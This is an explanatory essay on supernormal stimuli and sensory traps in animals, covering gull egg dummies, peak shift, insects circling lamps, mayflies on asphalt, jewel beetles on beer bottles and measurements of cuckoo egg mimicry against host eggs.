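Selection can favor one response rule over another only if animals meet objects that the rules treat differently. A gull that prefers larger eggs without limit and a gull whose preference stops at the largest egg a gull can lay will treat every natural clutch alike and raise the same number of young. Nothing selects against the unlimited preference until someone makes a larger egg, and it may well be the simpler rule for a nervous system to carry out.

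The biologists Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist called such untested responses hidden preferences, and demonstrated them in small artificial neural networks. Freeman objects that these networks were trained on only a few patterns of on-or-off elements and then tested on many others of the same kind, so their odd preferences may simply reflect the limited training. However, she accepts the underlying idea that selection does not act on responses to every possible stimulus.

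This explains why a response might change in any direction outside the natural range, but not why it so often increases. Ghirlanda and Enquist offer an answer based on how strongly a stimulus activates each receptor in a sense organ. They define the overlap of two stimuli by multiplying their activations at each receptor and adding the products. An animal should respond more strongly to a new object the more that object overlaps with the stimulus the animal has learned or evolved to respond to, and the less it overlaps with the one the animal has learned or evolved to ignore.

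One example is the ringed plover, a small shorebird that lays light brown eggs with darker speckles on grey-brown sand or gravel. In a 1937 experiment, plovers preferred white dummy eggs with black speckles. Suppose that one receptor receives light from the egg's background and another from a speckle, and that brighter surfaces activate them more strongly. The numbers below are invented.

| Object | Activation of the two receptors | Overlap with egg | Overlap with nest | Difference |
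|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest floor | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Natural egg | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| White dummy, black speckles | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Dark dummy, pale speckles | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.08 |

The white dummy scores twice as high as the egg because it differs from the nest floor in the same way as the egg, but more strongly. The model also predicts that plovers would like a dark egg with pale speckles even less than an egg the colour of the ground. The 1937 experiment included no such dummies, so Ghirlanda and Enquist call their explanation provisional.

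Learning can produce a similar bias, which psychologists call peak shift. When an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one does not, it may respond most strongly to a third that differs from the unrewarded one in the same way as the rewarded one, but more. In 1959 the psychologist Harley Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a yellow-green light of 550 nanometres and not at a light of a longer wavelength. The closer the unrewarded light was to 550 nanometres, the further the pigeons' peak response shifted towards shorter wavelengths.

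The same subtraction reproduces the pattern. Let the overlap between two wavelengths d nanometres apart be e^(−d²/450). This is 1 for identical lights, 0.80 at 10 nanometres apart and 0.03 at 40. If the rewarded light is at 550 and the unrewarded light at 560, the rewarded light scores 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, while a light at 540 scores 0.80 − 0.41 = 0.39, close to the maximum. If the unrewarded light is at 590, the two hardly overlap and the peak stays at about 549. The scores only rank the lights, so a score twice as high does not mean a pigeon would peck twice as often.

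The direction of the shift depends on what the animal has learned to ignore, so it can be towards a weaker stimulus as well as a stronger one. In one experiment, one group of rats learned to respond to a noise of 78 decibels and not to one of 87, and another group learned the reverse. In both groups, responses rose from the unrewarded noise level to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it. Zebra finches learn from their parents to tell the sexes apart, and males prefer a beak colour that is further from their father's than their mother's is.

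Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed such evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, and much the same patterns in learned and inherited responses. When a change only redistributes a constant amount of stimulation among the receptors, as a change of wavelength roughly does, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus and are not much stronger than the response to it. But when the stimulus becomes more intense, responses often keep rising and can become considerably stronger than those to anything familiar. The fritillaries fit this pattern, since they preferred a particular hue but responded more to faster fluttering, up to what Magnus took to be the limit of their eyesight.

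The overlap model is incomplete. It predicts a larger shift after a finer discrimination, as Hanson found in pigeons. But *Generalization of color by chickens* reports that the shift in poultry chicks was smaller after they had learned to tell similar colours apart than after they had learned a coarse difference. Learning a fine distinction may sharpen the response itself, which a fixed measure of overlap does not account for.

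Another explanation is that the preference is beneficial under natural conditions. Kral (2016), in *Implications of insect responses to supernormal visual releasing stimuli in intersexual communication*, relates supernormal responses in insects to a general tendency to respond most strongly to whatever is associated with the highest relative reward. If larger females carry more eggs, a male that prefers larger females benefits. This is compatible with the overlap model, since a reward within the natural range can set the direction of a preference that continues beyond that range. The explanation fits the black-tipped tern bill less well, because that bill brings a summer chick no extra food.

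### How little has to be right

A dummy can be unrealistic in most respects and still trigger a response if one or two of its features are strong enough. Herring gulls rolled in cylinders and prisms and sat on them, though less readily than on egg-shaped dummies. When the effects of features add up, a large size can make up for a bad shape. Black-headed gulls are even less selective when they clear eggshells from their nests, which helps to hide the brood from predators. *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L* found that they carried off dummies of every colour, though white and khaki ones were particularly effective at prompting removal. Removing a harmless object takes only a moment, whereas a shell left beside the eggs makes them easier for crows to find.

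The important features of a dummy still have to be right. Red dummies could make herring gulls break off incubation. Freeman's painted paper butterflies attracted no males, apparently because watercolour on white paper was too pale an orange. Car indicator lights, which looked less like butterflies but were a brighter orange, did attract males.

Exaggerated dummies are therefore precise only in that they depend on a specific bias in the receiver. They are poor copies of the natural object and do not fit one individual better than another. In the gull experiments, any individual fit arose through changes in the gulls' preferences. Gulls that had incubated a peculiar dummy later preferred to retrieve that type, unless this conflicted with a strong existing preference.

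How crude an object can be and still elicit a response also depends on how much mistakes harmed the receiver's ancestors. Delius notes that herring gulls, unlike some other species, are under no selective pressure to recognize their eggs precisely. A zitting cisticola, whose nests are parasitized by cuckoo finches, would probably soon reject an oversized green egg.

### The experimenter as a hidden designer

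Dummy experiments may also involve design. The Groningen group chose each new test based on the gull's earlier choices, a procedure it described as "playing chess with the gulls". Dummies that did well led to further dummies, so the gull's response affected which versions came next, much as a host's response affects which cuckoo eggs survive. A researcher who tries two hundred eggs and reports the best has also carried out a search, even though the eggs don't reproduce.

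The objection is right about the most elaborate dummies. Nobody would come up with a red rod with three white bands by accident, and we can't tell from its success how often an arbitrary red object would work. Textbooks also tend to report the dummies that worked, which makes animals seem easier to fool than they are.

But most of these effects need very little searching. In the ten-feature model of egg mimicry, only one change in ten helps by the end, whereas if a response rises with size, half of all random changes in size help until something else, such as fear, intervenes. An experimenter can find the right direction by comparing one larger and one smaller egg with the normal egg. Some supernormal stimuli require no search at all. Nobody designed car indicators to attract fritillaries or street lamps to attract moths, and the brighter orange of male fritillaries was a stronger stimulus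 than the females' without an experimenter adjusting it.

Unlike selection on cuckoos, Baerends and his colleagues were also trying to learn the gulls' rule, so they needed the dummies that failed as much as those that succeeded. They tested the features that occurred to them, varying size, shape, colour and speckling in steps. Selection can also act on features that no ornithologist would think to measure.

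### Images evolved to excite neurons

An algorithm can search much as selection does. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from cells in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that responds to complex shapes such as faces. They showed a monkey pictures made by an artificial neural network, each generated from a list of 4,096 numbers, and measured how strongly a cell fired at each one. An algorithm then recombined and slightly altered the lists behind the most effective pictures to make the next set. After many rounds, the pictures often excited the cell more than any natural photograph the team had tried.

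Some of the evolved pictures contained recognizable fragments, such as parts of faces or bodies, mixed with shapes and textures that belonged to no particular object. They were poor copies of anything in the monkey's world, just as the giant egg was a poor copy of an oystercatcher's egg. But nobody had to guess which feature to exaggerate, because the search could adjust thousands of numbers at once, including combinations that people have no name for.

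Researchers have also fitted stimuli to individual cells. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, recorded from the visual cortex of mice, trained a network to predict each cell's responses and used it to compute the image that should excite that cell most. When they showed these images to the same mice, each image tended to excite its target cell more than it excited other cells. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a similar approach in macaques and raised firing rates at many recording sites above the highest that natural images had produced.

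These images fall between a dummy and a cuckoo's egg. The receiver's response determined which versions lasted, as it does with the egg, so repeated selection could fit them closely to their target. But no organism gained anything from the response, and the cells had no descendants that could evolve a defence. The search was also limited, because the network that generated the macaque pictures was trained on photographs and could produce only certain kinds of image. Strong firing in a cell also differs from a mistake in behaviour, since a gull that rolls in a giant egg may neglect its own, whereas the macaques only had to keep their eyes on a screen.

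## Artificial lights and other accidental traps

People didn't design lamps, roads and beer bottles to attract animals, but the mistakes these objects cause can kill an animal or make it lose all its offspring. Measurements of how insects fly near lamps suggest that a moth circles a porch light because it loses track of which way is up, rather than because the light is a supernormal stimulus that attracts it by being brighter than the moon.

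### How a lamp traps a flying insect

Biologists had several explanations for why insects gather at lamps. Insects might fly towards light to escape, as they would towards a gap in the leaves, or they might mistake the lamp for the moon and steer by it. The lamp's heat might attract them, or its glare might blind them. Choosing between these explanations required three-dimensional flight paths, which hardly anyone had because small, fast animals are hard to track in the dark. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) recorded such paths in Costa Rica for *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, using paired high-speed cameras and infrared lighting, which insects presumably cannot see.

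The 477 recordings, mostly a second or two long, include insects from ten orders. Some insects orbited a lamp with their bodies banked towards it. Others climbed steeply as they flew away, losing speed until they stalled. Insects that passed directly over the lamp often flipped upside down and dived towards the ground. At least one of these patterns occurred in 119 of the 127 recordings around an ultraviolet tube, but in only 3 of the 41 made in the dark.

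A single reflex can produce all three. Most flying insects turn their backs towards the brightest part of their surroundings, which biologists call the dorsal light response. The sky has been the brightest part throughout the history of insect flight, even at night, so the reflex helped keep insects level. An insect's wings push it upwards and forwards relative to its own body. If a lamp is on its left, the insect rolls to the left, and part of the lift then pulls it into a circle around the lamp. If the lamp is behind it, turning its back towards the light tips its head up, and it climbs until it stalls. If the lamp is underneath, the insect rolls over and its wings drive it downwards.

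To measure the tilt, Fabian and his team glued tiny frames with reflective markers to moths and dragonflies and flew them in a tent two metres across. They scored each insect's tilt from −1, directly away from the lamp, to 1, directly towards it. Two species of dragonfly, yellow underwing moths and an atlas moth averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. Common darter dragonflies flying in the dark scored 0.17. Yellow underwings banked at a median of 14 degrees under diffuse light from above and 48 degrees near a lamp. All four kinds of insect flew mostly at right angles to the lamp and seldom straight towards it.

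If the reflex is responsible, the same kind of light should do little harm when it comes from where the sky would be. The researchers stretched a white sheet about two and a half metres above the ground and lit it from below with an ultraviolet lamp, shielded so that its direct light did not reach the insects. In 47 of 55 recordings, none of the three patterns occurred. The insects' paths under the sheet were typically 1.21 times as long as the straight-line distance they covered, compared with 3.21 times around a bare lamp. With the sheet on the ground and the lamp shining down on it, insects turned upside down in 42 of 46 recordings. Both sheets spread the light, so the overhead sheet did little harm at least partly because of the direction its light came from.

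Fabian and colleagues also tested the moon theory. An insect that steers by the moon should keep it on the same side, and should do the same with a lamp it mistakes for the moon. When they switched between two lamps while insects were circling, 37 insects went on to orbit the second lamp, and 25 of them reversed direction, which put the light on their other side. More than half of the 37 were butterflies, but 9 of the 12 owlet moths, which are mostly nocturnal, also reversed. In computer simulations, most insects stayed near a lamp just by turning their backs to the light, without any attraction to it.

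A lamp is therefore mainly a misplaced cue. It has to be bright enough to compete with the night sky, but an insect under a brightly lit sheet flies normally. The insect need not prefer anything about the lamp, whereas a gull that prefers an oversized dummy egg is responding to an exaggerated egg-like feature.

### What the reflex leaves unexplained

The explanation applies best within a few metres of a lamp. Fabian and colleagues did not test how insects arrive from further away, and they cite an experiment in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at it. Lamps may therefore mostly catch insects that were passing anyway. It is also unclear why insects do not tilt towards a low moon.

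The two exceptions to the rule were oleander hawkmoths and vinegar flies, which flew level over upward-facing lamps in the laboratory. Yet lamps in the field readily catch oleander hawkmoths. In Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Attracted to Light at Night*, Fabian suggests that some species may be able to suppress or strengthen the response depending on the circumstances. His team tested only three oleander hawkmoths, so their behaviour is more a reason for further study than a refutation of the rule.

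The dorsal light response helps a flying moth stay level, so it does not explain why a walking moth would climb onto a lamp. Jägerbrand, Andersson and Nilsson Tengelin (2023), in *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light*, put greater wax moths one at a time into a dark box with a lamp at one end. None flew straight to the lamp, but they walked on it more often when it was brighter. The increase began at around 60 candelas per square metre, when the middle of the box was slightly brighter than ground lit by a full moon. Some real attraction may exist alongside the reflex, at least in this species, although the moths came from pet shops and only about a quarter of them flew at all.

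In October 2024, the biologist Jacqueline Degen and her colleagues published a study that used radar to track moths around streetlights. The University of Würzburg reports that the moths' disorientation depended on whether the moon was above or below the horizon, and Degen said that they did not yet understand why. The moon could play a role in how lamps affect moths over longer distances, but the finding does not revive the theory that moths circle a lamp because they mistake it for the moon.

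### Roads that resemble water

Mayflies live in water as larvae and have only a short adult life in which to mate and lay eggs. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species swarming over a road near a mountain creek outside Budapest and laying their eggs on it. Each female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none laid on asphalt survive.

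The cue is polarization. Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. Direct sunlight vibrates equally in all of these perpendicular directions, but light reflected at an angle from a smooth, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally. The degree of polarization runs from 0 per cent, for light that vibrates equally in all of them, to 100 per cent, for light that vibrates in only one. In nature, a large surface that reflects horizontally polarized light is usually water.

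Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a small square of each in half a minute. At the height of one evening's swarm, 166 landed on the square of shiny black plastic and none on the shiny white plastic or the aluminium foil. The table gives each surface's brightness as a percentage of the foil's.

| Surface | Brightness | Degree of polarization | Mayflies' response |
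|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | Strongest |
| Dry asphalt | 26% | 31% | Strong |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18% | 15% | Weak |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | Almost none |
| Shiny white plastic | 98% | 8% | Almost none |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | Almost none |
| Aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | Almost none |

Brightness cannot explain the choice, because the matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic. Smell and temperature cannot explain it either, because both plastics were polyethylene and the sheets did not differ in temperature. The direction of polarization mattered too. Mayflies followed a black sheet that the researchers carried slowly and kept level, but they ignored one held upright, which does not reflect horizontally polarized light.

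Asphalt seems to exaggerate this cue. Ripples on a creek vary the direction of polarization, and some light enters the water and comes back out vertically polarized, which weakens the overall effect. Asphalt has no ripples and absorbs the light that enters it, so the light it reflects is more uniformly horizontally polarized. Kriska and colleagues call asphalt a supernormal stimulus, but they did not offer mayflies a direct choice between asphalt and open water, and the road had other advantages. It lay under open sky, which mayflies need for mating, and its warmth kept them active for about 15 minutes longer in the evening. Better evidence is that a few square metres of black plastic, which polarizes reflected light even more strongly, drew all the mayflies swarming over the road for tens of metres around.

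Surfaces of this kind existed long before roads. Natural tar seeps such as those at Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles trapped water insects during the ice ages, probably for the same reason. Such surfaces are now more common, and people have added lamps to them. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes females of one species flying up the Danube until a bridge interrupts the polarized reflection of the river. They swarm around the bridge lamps and then lay their eggs on the asphalt. Earlier observers of such swarms recorded 1.5 million mayflies on one lit road surface in a single night. The lamp and the road cause separate errors, because the lamp attracts the insects and keeps them near the road, where they are most likely to mistake the asphalt for water.

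### Beetles on bottles

In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male jewel beetle trying to mate with an empty beer bottle by a road near Dongara in Western Australia. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes how males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are large and cannot fly. The bottles, a squat type called stubbies, were golden brown like the females and had rows of small bumps near the base that resembled the dimples on a female's wing cases.

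Gwynne and Rentz, who published their observations in 1983, set out four stubby beer bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their report that two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the researchers removed it. The bottles had long been dry, so beer did not attract the beetles.

A bottle is far larger than a female but only a fair match in colour and texture, so size was the exaggerated cue. The test offered only bottles, so it did not establish whether a male would choose a bottle over a female. Males that search for large brown objects on the ground would land on stubbies even if the extra size did not make them more attractive.

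Other sightings suggest that colour matters more than the bumps. *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879* (Weir, 2008), which also corrects the species name given in the 1983 paper, mentions a male photographed on a piece of orange peel. In *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, Mitchell (2016) reports that rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange equipment, including safety vests, traffic cones and vehicle indicators. None of these is shaped much like a beetle, and a vest is not hard or dimpled.

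Mitchell confirms that newer bottles are mostly darker and lack the bumps, but describes the popular story that a brewery changed them to save the beetles as a rumour. KUNC reports that story as fact and adds that bottles had a noticeable effect on the beetle population. Mitchell writes that the bottles were not considered a threat to the species, because so much of the bush has no bottles in it. Mitchell's version is more credible, since it draws on the parks department that manages the beetles' habitat. Manufacturers do sometimes respond to a trap. According to KUNC, hummingbirds in the American Midwest died after touching red insulators on electric fences, apparently taking them for flowers, and the company stopped making them red.

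### What sets off the error and what stops it

The traps are imprecise, in that very different objects can cause each of these errors. Open fires, oil lamps and modern LEDs all trap insects, and mayflies have laid eggs on asphalt, plastic sheeting and car bodywork. The traps also don't fit any one individual better than another.

Even a large change to the object makes no difference unless it alters the feature to which the animal responds, and a small change to that feature can be enough to remove the effect. In a dark-sky reserve in Germany, *Reducing the fatal attraction of nocturnal insects* compared ordinary road lamps with shielded lamps designed to light only the road. Dimming the ordinary lamps to a fifth of their brightness did not significantly reduce the number of insects they attracted, but the shielded lamps attracted hardly more insects than lamps that were switched off. This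 is roughly what the dorsal light response would predict, because a dimmed lamp may still be the brightest thing an insect can see, whereas an insect outside the beam of a shielded lamp sees little of its light.

Colour can matter as much as direction. Fabian and colleagues released small insects in a clear tank lit from below with ultraviolet light, and all except the vinegar flies tipped over and crashed soon after take-off. Under white light, none of the true flies crashed. In *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024) exposed 428 wild moths of 64 species to pulses like those of passing headlights. They used cool and warm light from two types of LED, matched in colour and intensity for human eyes. Cool light from LEDs with a phosphor coating led to more erratic flight and more flight towards the light. Lamps that look alike to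 people may therefore affect moths differently.

Mayflies have a fairly sharp threshold for detecting polarized light. They responded a little to the cloth that polarized light by 15 per cent and hardly at all to the 9 per cent cloth, so Kriska and colleagues place the limit of their sensitivity between the two. A rougher surface can bring an object's polarization below that limit. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports that a black surface with the microscopic texture of a rose petal was practically unattractive to mayflies, while smooth black plastic beside it drew many. However, not every dull surface is rough enough. *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces* found that matt paint did not make black cars safe for insects attracted to polarized light.

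These accidental traps depend on only one or two features, so objects made with no animal in mind can often meet the requirements, and a designer who knows the feature can easily remove the trap. A cuckoo egg, by contrast, is hard to improve as a mimic because a host may check many features at once.

### Victims that evolve

In a study published in 2016, the ecologists Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert tested whether moths in lit places have evolved a weaker response to lamps. *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths* (Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues, 2024) describes their experiment. They collected young caterpillars of the spindle ermine, a small white moth, from five brightly lit urban populations and six dark rural ones in Switzerland and France, and raised them all under the same conditions. They then released the adults at one end of a large cage with a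 light trap at the other, and counted how many were in the trap after eight hours. The urban moths' response was 30 per cent weaker than the rural moths'.

The moths might have evolved to be less sensitive to light, or they might have been flying less. Van de Schoot and colleagues measured 680 of the same moths, which had been frozen since the experiment. Urban males had wings about 4 per cent smaller in area than those of rural males, and urban females had slightly narrower wings than rural females. Females with smaller wings were less likely to have flown to the light, and males showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. These results support the explanation that urban moths were flying less.

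If so, the urban moths have reduced their exposure to the mistake rather than corrected it, and may therefore be less able to reach new food plants or mates. Losing a reflex that keeps an insect upright in flight could be harmful, so flying less may be the easier change to evolve. But lamps may not be the cause. The spindle trees the caterpillars feed on grow in scattered patches in cities, and selection could favour moths that stay where they hatched even if the streets were dark. The evidence for a genetic change is also incomplete. The researchers collected the caterpillars after they had hatched in the city or the country, so their mothers' condition or their own first days could have affected them. Raising two generations under the same conditions would help to separate these influences from genetic differences.

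A female mayfly loses every egg she lays on a road, so selection against the error should be strong wherever roads run beside streams. But demanding stronger polarization before laying would not help her, because she would reject much of the creek before she rejected the road. She would need either an upper limit on polarization, which might exclude calm water, or a second cue. Many water insects leave an unsuitable surface soon after landing, apparently after checking something other than its reflection, but Kriska and colleagues saw no such behaviour in their six species.

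### When predators use the trap

An animal that makes a predictable mistake in a predictable place is easy to catch, even for a predator that did nothing to lure it there. For example, Gwynne and Rentz saw ants biting the soft parts of a male jewel beetle that would not let go of a bottle.

Predators also gather at lamps. *Mitigating light pollution impacts on arthropods based on light‐emitting diode properties* reports a count of 458,693 insects, spiders and other arthropods at 36 streetlights and 6 unlit plots. Spiders, ants and predatory beetles were significantly more numerous at the lit lamps, where flying insects were also far more common. The study did not observe hunting, so some of the predators may have come for the light rather than the prey. But a spider that spins its web beside a lamp almost certainly benefits from the insects circling it.

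Light can also weaken the prey's defences. Many moths can hear bats, and they turn away from distant ones and make sudden dives or loops when one is about to strike. Moths in lit surroundings dive and loop less often. To test whether light also affects turning away, Hügel and Goerlitz (2020), in *Light might suppress both types of sound‐evoked antipredator flight in moths*, played the calls of hunting bats at light traps. The calls should have reduced the catch if the moths' defences were working normally, but they made no difference. Light may therefore suppress both defences, although the result would be the same if the moths had not taken the recordings for real bats.

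A spider at a lamp benefits from the insects' mistake but did not cause it, so it is not yet an exploiter. Spiders could start to evolve as exploiters if those that settle near light leave more young and pass on the tendency. Moths that circle lamps would then die more often, which would strengthen selection for moths that avoid lamps. This would still be only half of an arms race. Selection could improve where spiders build and how they hunt, but not the lure, because the spiders' survival does not affect which lamps a city buys.

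People who trap insects exploit these responses deliberately. Written records of light traps go back about 2,000 years, and collectors have since compared lamps of different wavelengths, on moonlit and moonless nights and in all kinds of weather, to catch more. Collectors were shining lamps onto white sheets, a standard method, long before Fabian and his colleagues filmed insects turning upside down above one. Kriska and colleagues recommend a sheet of black plastic to researchers who want to bring a mayfly swarm within reach. In both cases people keep the versions that work, so the insects' response affects which lures persist, as a host's response does with cuckoo eggs.

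## Measurements of cuckoo eggs against host eggs

Researchers checking the nests of fork-tailed drongos in southern Zambia have sometimes overlooked an African cuckoo's egg until it hatched. Yet the drongos probably throw out more than 90% of the cuckoo eggs laid in their nests. To explain both facts, researchers have to measure eggs as a bird would see them, and distinguish how well cuckoo eggs match host eggs in general from how well a single cuckoo egg matches the host eggs in its nest.

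### Measuring a match as a bird would see it

People are poor judges of egg colour because they have three types of cone, the cells in the eye that detect colour, whereas birds have four, one of which responds to ultraviolet or violet light. Researchers therefore start with a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, held the probe 5 millimetres from the shell, avoided the dark markings and averaged five readings of the background.

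Researchers then multiply the reflectance at each wavelength by the light available in the nest and by the sensitivity of one type of cone, and add up the products. The total, called a cone catch, estimates how strongly the egg stimulates that type of cone. The ratios among the four cone catches represent the egg's colour. Birds also have double cones, which seem to register luminance, or how light or dark a surface is. Researchers lack sensitivity data for most hosts, so they use data from better-studied birds, such as the blue tit for African warblers and the Indian peafowl for drongos.

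A difference in cone catch matters only if it exceeds the random noise in the cones. Researchers express it in just noticeable differences, or JNDs. For a single type of cone, the difference between two eggs with catches Q₁ and Q₂ is

|ln(Q₁ / Q₂)| / e,

where e is the noise as a fraction of the signal. Antonov, Stokke and colleagues (2012), in *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals*, set e at 0.05, so a 5 per cent difference in catch comes to about one JND. The full formula for colour combines the four types so that overall brightness cancels out. By convention, birds cannot detect a difference below 1 JND, and have trouble with one below 3 even in good light. The model has successfully predicted what birds can tell apart, but applying it to drongos means assuming that they see much as peafowl do.

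Markings need a separate analysis. A computer filters a photograph of the egg into seven images, each keeping detail of a different size, and adds up the squared pixel values in each. The image with the highest total gives the size of the main markings. That image's share of the overall total shows how much that size dominates, and the overall total measures how strongly the markings stand out from the background. Converting the photograph to pure black and white shows how much of the shell the markings cover and how unevenly they are spread between its two ends.

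Discriminant analysis, a statistical method, finds the combination of measurements that best separates the two species' eggs and uses it to assign each egg to a species. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the closer the method's accuracy is to half, the better the mimicry.

### Near-perfect eggs that drongos reject

Jess Lund and colleagues applied these methods to drongos in *When perfection isn't enough* (2023), using eggs from four breeding seasons between 2009 and 2019. Cuckoos had parasitized 17.3 per cent of 196 drongo nests. This is probably an underestimate, because the drongos may have removed other cuckoo eggs before anyone saw them. Both species' eggs range from white to reddish brown and from plain to heavily blotched.

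On average, cuckoo and drongo eggs differed by 0.12 just-noticeable differences (JND) in background colour and 0.56 JND in luminance. If the visual model is right, a drongo could not see either difference. The eggs did not differ significantly in size or shape. The only clear difference in pattern was in how much of the shell the markings covered and how they were spread, probably because blotched eggs were more common among the cuckoos. Discriminant analysis correctly identified 65.0 per cent of cuckoo eggs and 67.1 per cent of drongo eggs. Without the coverage measure, it did not do significantly better than chance.

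The figure of 0.12 JND compares two populations, however, and the difference a drongo sees in her own nest can be large even when the population averages match.

To find out what drongos respond to, Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 nests with an egg from another drongo's nest, to stand in for a cuckoo egg, and monitored the nests for four days. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs and accepted 38. Real cuckoo eggs probably fare worse, because the researchers chose foreign eggs that resembled the host's own where they could. They expected drongos to accept only about 10 of 114 randomly chosen eggs, too few to show how accepted eggs differed from rejected ones. In six nests the drongos threw out one of their own eggs, and in four of those they kept the foreign one.

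No single feature accounted for the drongos' rejections. The best predictor was the straight-line distance between the two eggs, with five measures of pattern as coordinates. One large mismatch or several small ones can produce a large distance. Responding to any kind of mismatch makes sense for a host whose parasite has no consistent flaw, because the feature that distinguishes a cuckoo's egg from the host's will vary from nest to nest. The distance explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in the drongos' responses.

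Adding colour did not improve the prediction, which is odd if rejection by drongos made the cuckoos' colours so accurate. Favouring similar stand-ins may have left few large colour mismatches for the drongos to reject, although Lund and colleagues consider the overall range of mismatches similar to that of real cuckoo eggs.

The team then paired a random drongo egg with a random cuckoo egg 1,000 times and used the relationship between distance and rejection to predict each outcome, which gave a rejection rate of 93.7 per cent. To test how much of this depended on variety, they also compared an imaginary cuckoo egg and drongo egg, each average for its species in every measure of pattern. Every cuckoo would achieve this match if each species laid only one type of egg, and the predicted rejection rate was 35.9 per cent. Most of the drongos' success therefore comes from variation among their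 eggs rather than from any general flaw in cuckoo eggs.

The 1,000 pairings reuse 28 cuckoo eggs about 36 times each, so they are not 1,000 independent observations. Adding one cuckoo egg of a type that half of all drongos accepted would raise the predicted acceptance rate from 6.3 to about 7.8 per cent. The contrast with the single-type case is more reliable than either prediction alone, because both predictions use the same eggs.

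A rejection rate of 93.7 per cent is hard to reconcile with the African cuckoo being fairly common. If a female lays 20 eggs a year, drongos will accept an average of 1.26, and only a fifth of drongo nests survive. She will produce about one fledgling every four years, whereas a common cuckoo laying as many eggs can expect more than five a year. Lund and colleagues estimate that an African cuckoo living eight or nine years would produce two fledglings, which could maintain the population only if every fledgling survived to breed. The team suggests that cuckoos from areas with less discerning drongos may be replenishing this population. Real drongos may also reject somewhat fewer eggs than the simulated ones.

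### A visible flaw that prinias ignore

Cuckoo finch eggs, by contrast, have an obvious flaw. They lack the fine dark scribbles that cover the eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small warbler that the cuckoo finch parasitizes in the same part of Zambia. Dixit, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured this flaw in *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* and tested whether it matters to prinias.

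Ordinary measures of marking size work poorly for scribbles, because a scribble is both long and thin. The team instead divided the square of the markings' perimeter by their area. A round spot of any size scores 4π, or about 13, while a straight line 20 times as long as it is wide scores about 88. A second measure, the number of separate markings minus the number of holes in them, is low when scribbles join markings together. With these measures included, discriminant analysis correctly identified 86 per cent of 123 cuckoo finch eggs and 91 per cent of 215 prinia eggs. The two new measures contributed most to the result.

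Dixit and colleagues then used a toothbrush bristle to paint five brown scribbles on each of 17 cuckoo finch eggs, and put the eggs in prinia nests. As controls, they painted 14 other eggs with blotches of about the same total area and 13 with scribbles in plain water. The brown scribbles made the eggs better copies of prinia eggs, but did not make prinias more likely to accept them. Prinias rejected 65 per cent of the scribbled eggs, 57 per cent of the blotched ones and 62 per cent of those painted with water.

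These percentages come from only 11, 8 and 8 rejections, so chance could hide a real effect. The combined controls had 16 rejections in 27 trials, or 59 per cent. If that is the true rate for eggs without scribbles, a standard 95 per cent interval puts the rate for scribbled eggs between about 34 and 87 per cent. Scribbles are therefore unlikely to halve the rate at which prinias reject eggs, but the experiment cannot rule out a fall from 59 to 49 per cent. That would give a cuckoo finch about a quarter more accepted eggs, which is easily enough for selection to act on. An experiment would need nearly 400 nests in each group to detect such a fall reliably.

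Other evidence is consistent with the experiment, though. The University of Cambridge reports that Spottiswoode and Stevens found no sign that prinias used the scribbles in more than 100 earlier trials, published in 2010. Birds are also typically about a tenth as sensitive to contrast as people, so prinias may not be able to see such fine lines. The scribbles may have some other function, such as camouflage. A close relative that cuckoo finches do not parasitize sometimes lays scribbled eggs too.

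### Which features hosts check

Prinias do respond to other features. In the 2010 study and its extension, Spottiswoode and Stevens gave each of 125 prinias an egg from another prinia's nest, and the birds rejected 63 of the eggs. Rejection depended on differences in colour, the size of the main markings, how much one marking size dominated and how the markings were spread over the shell. Apart from the scribbles, these were also the features that differed most between real cuckoo finch eggs and prinia eggs.

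Hosts' checks can make parasites accurate even if the features hosts check are not the ones that match best. A feature that the parasite already matches gives a host no information, so hosts do better to respond to features that still differ. Selection on the parasite then acts on those features until hosts gain more by responding to others. Drongos may represent a later stage of this process, in which no feature still differs consistently and only an overall comparison works.

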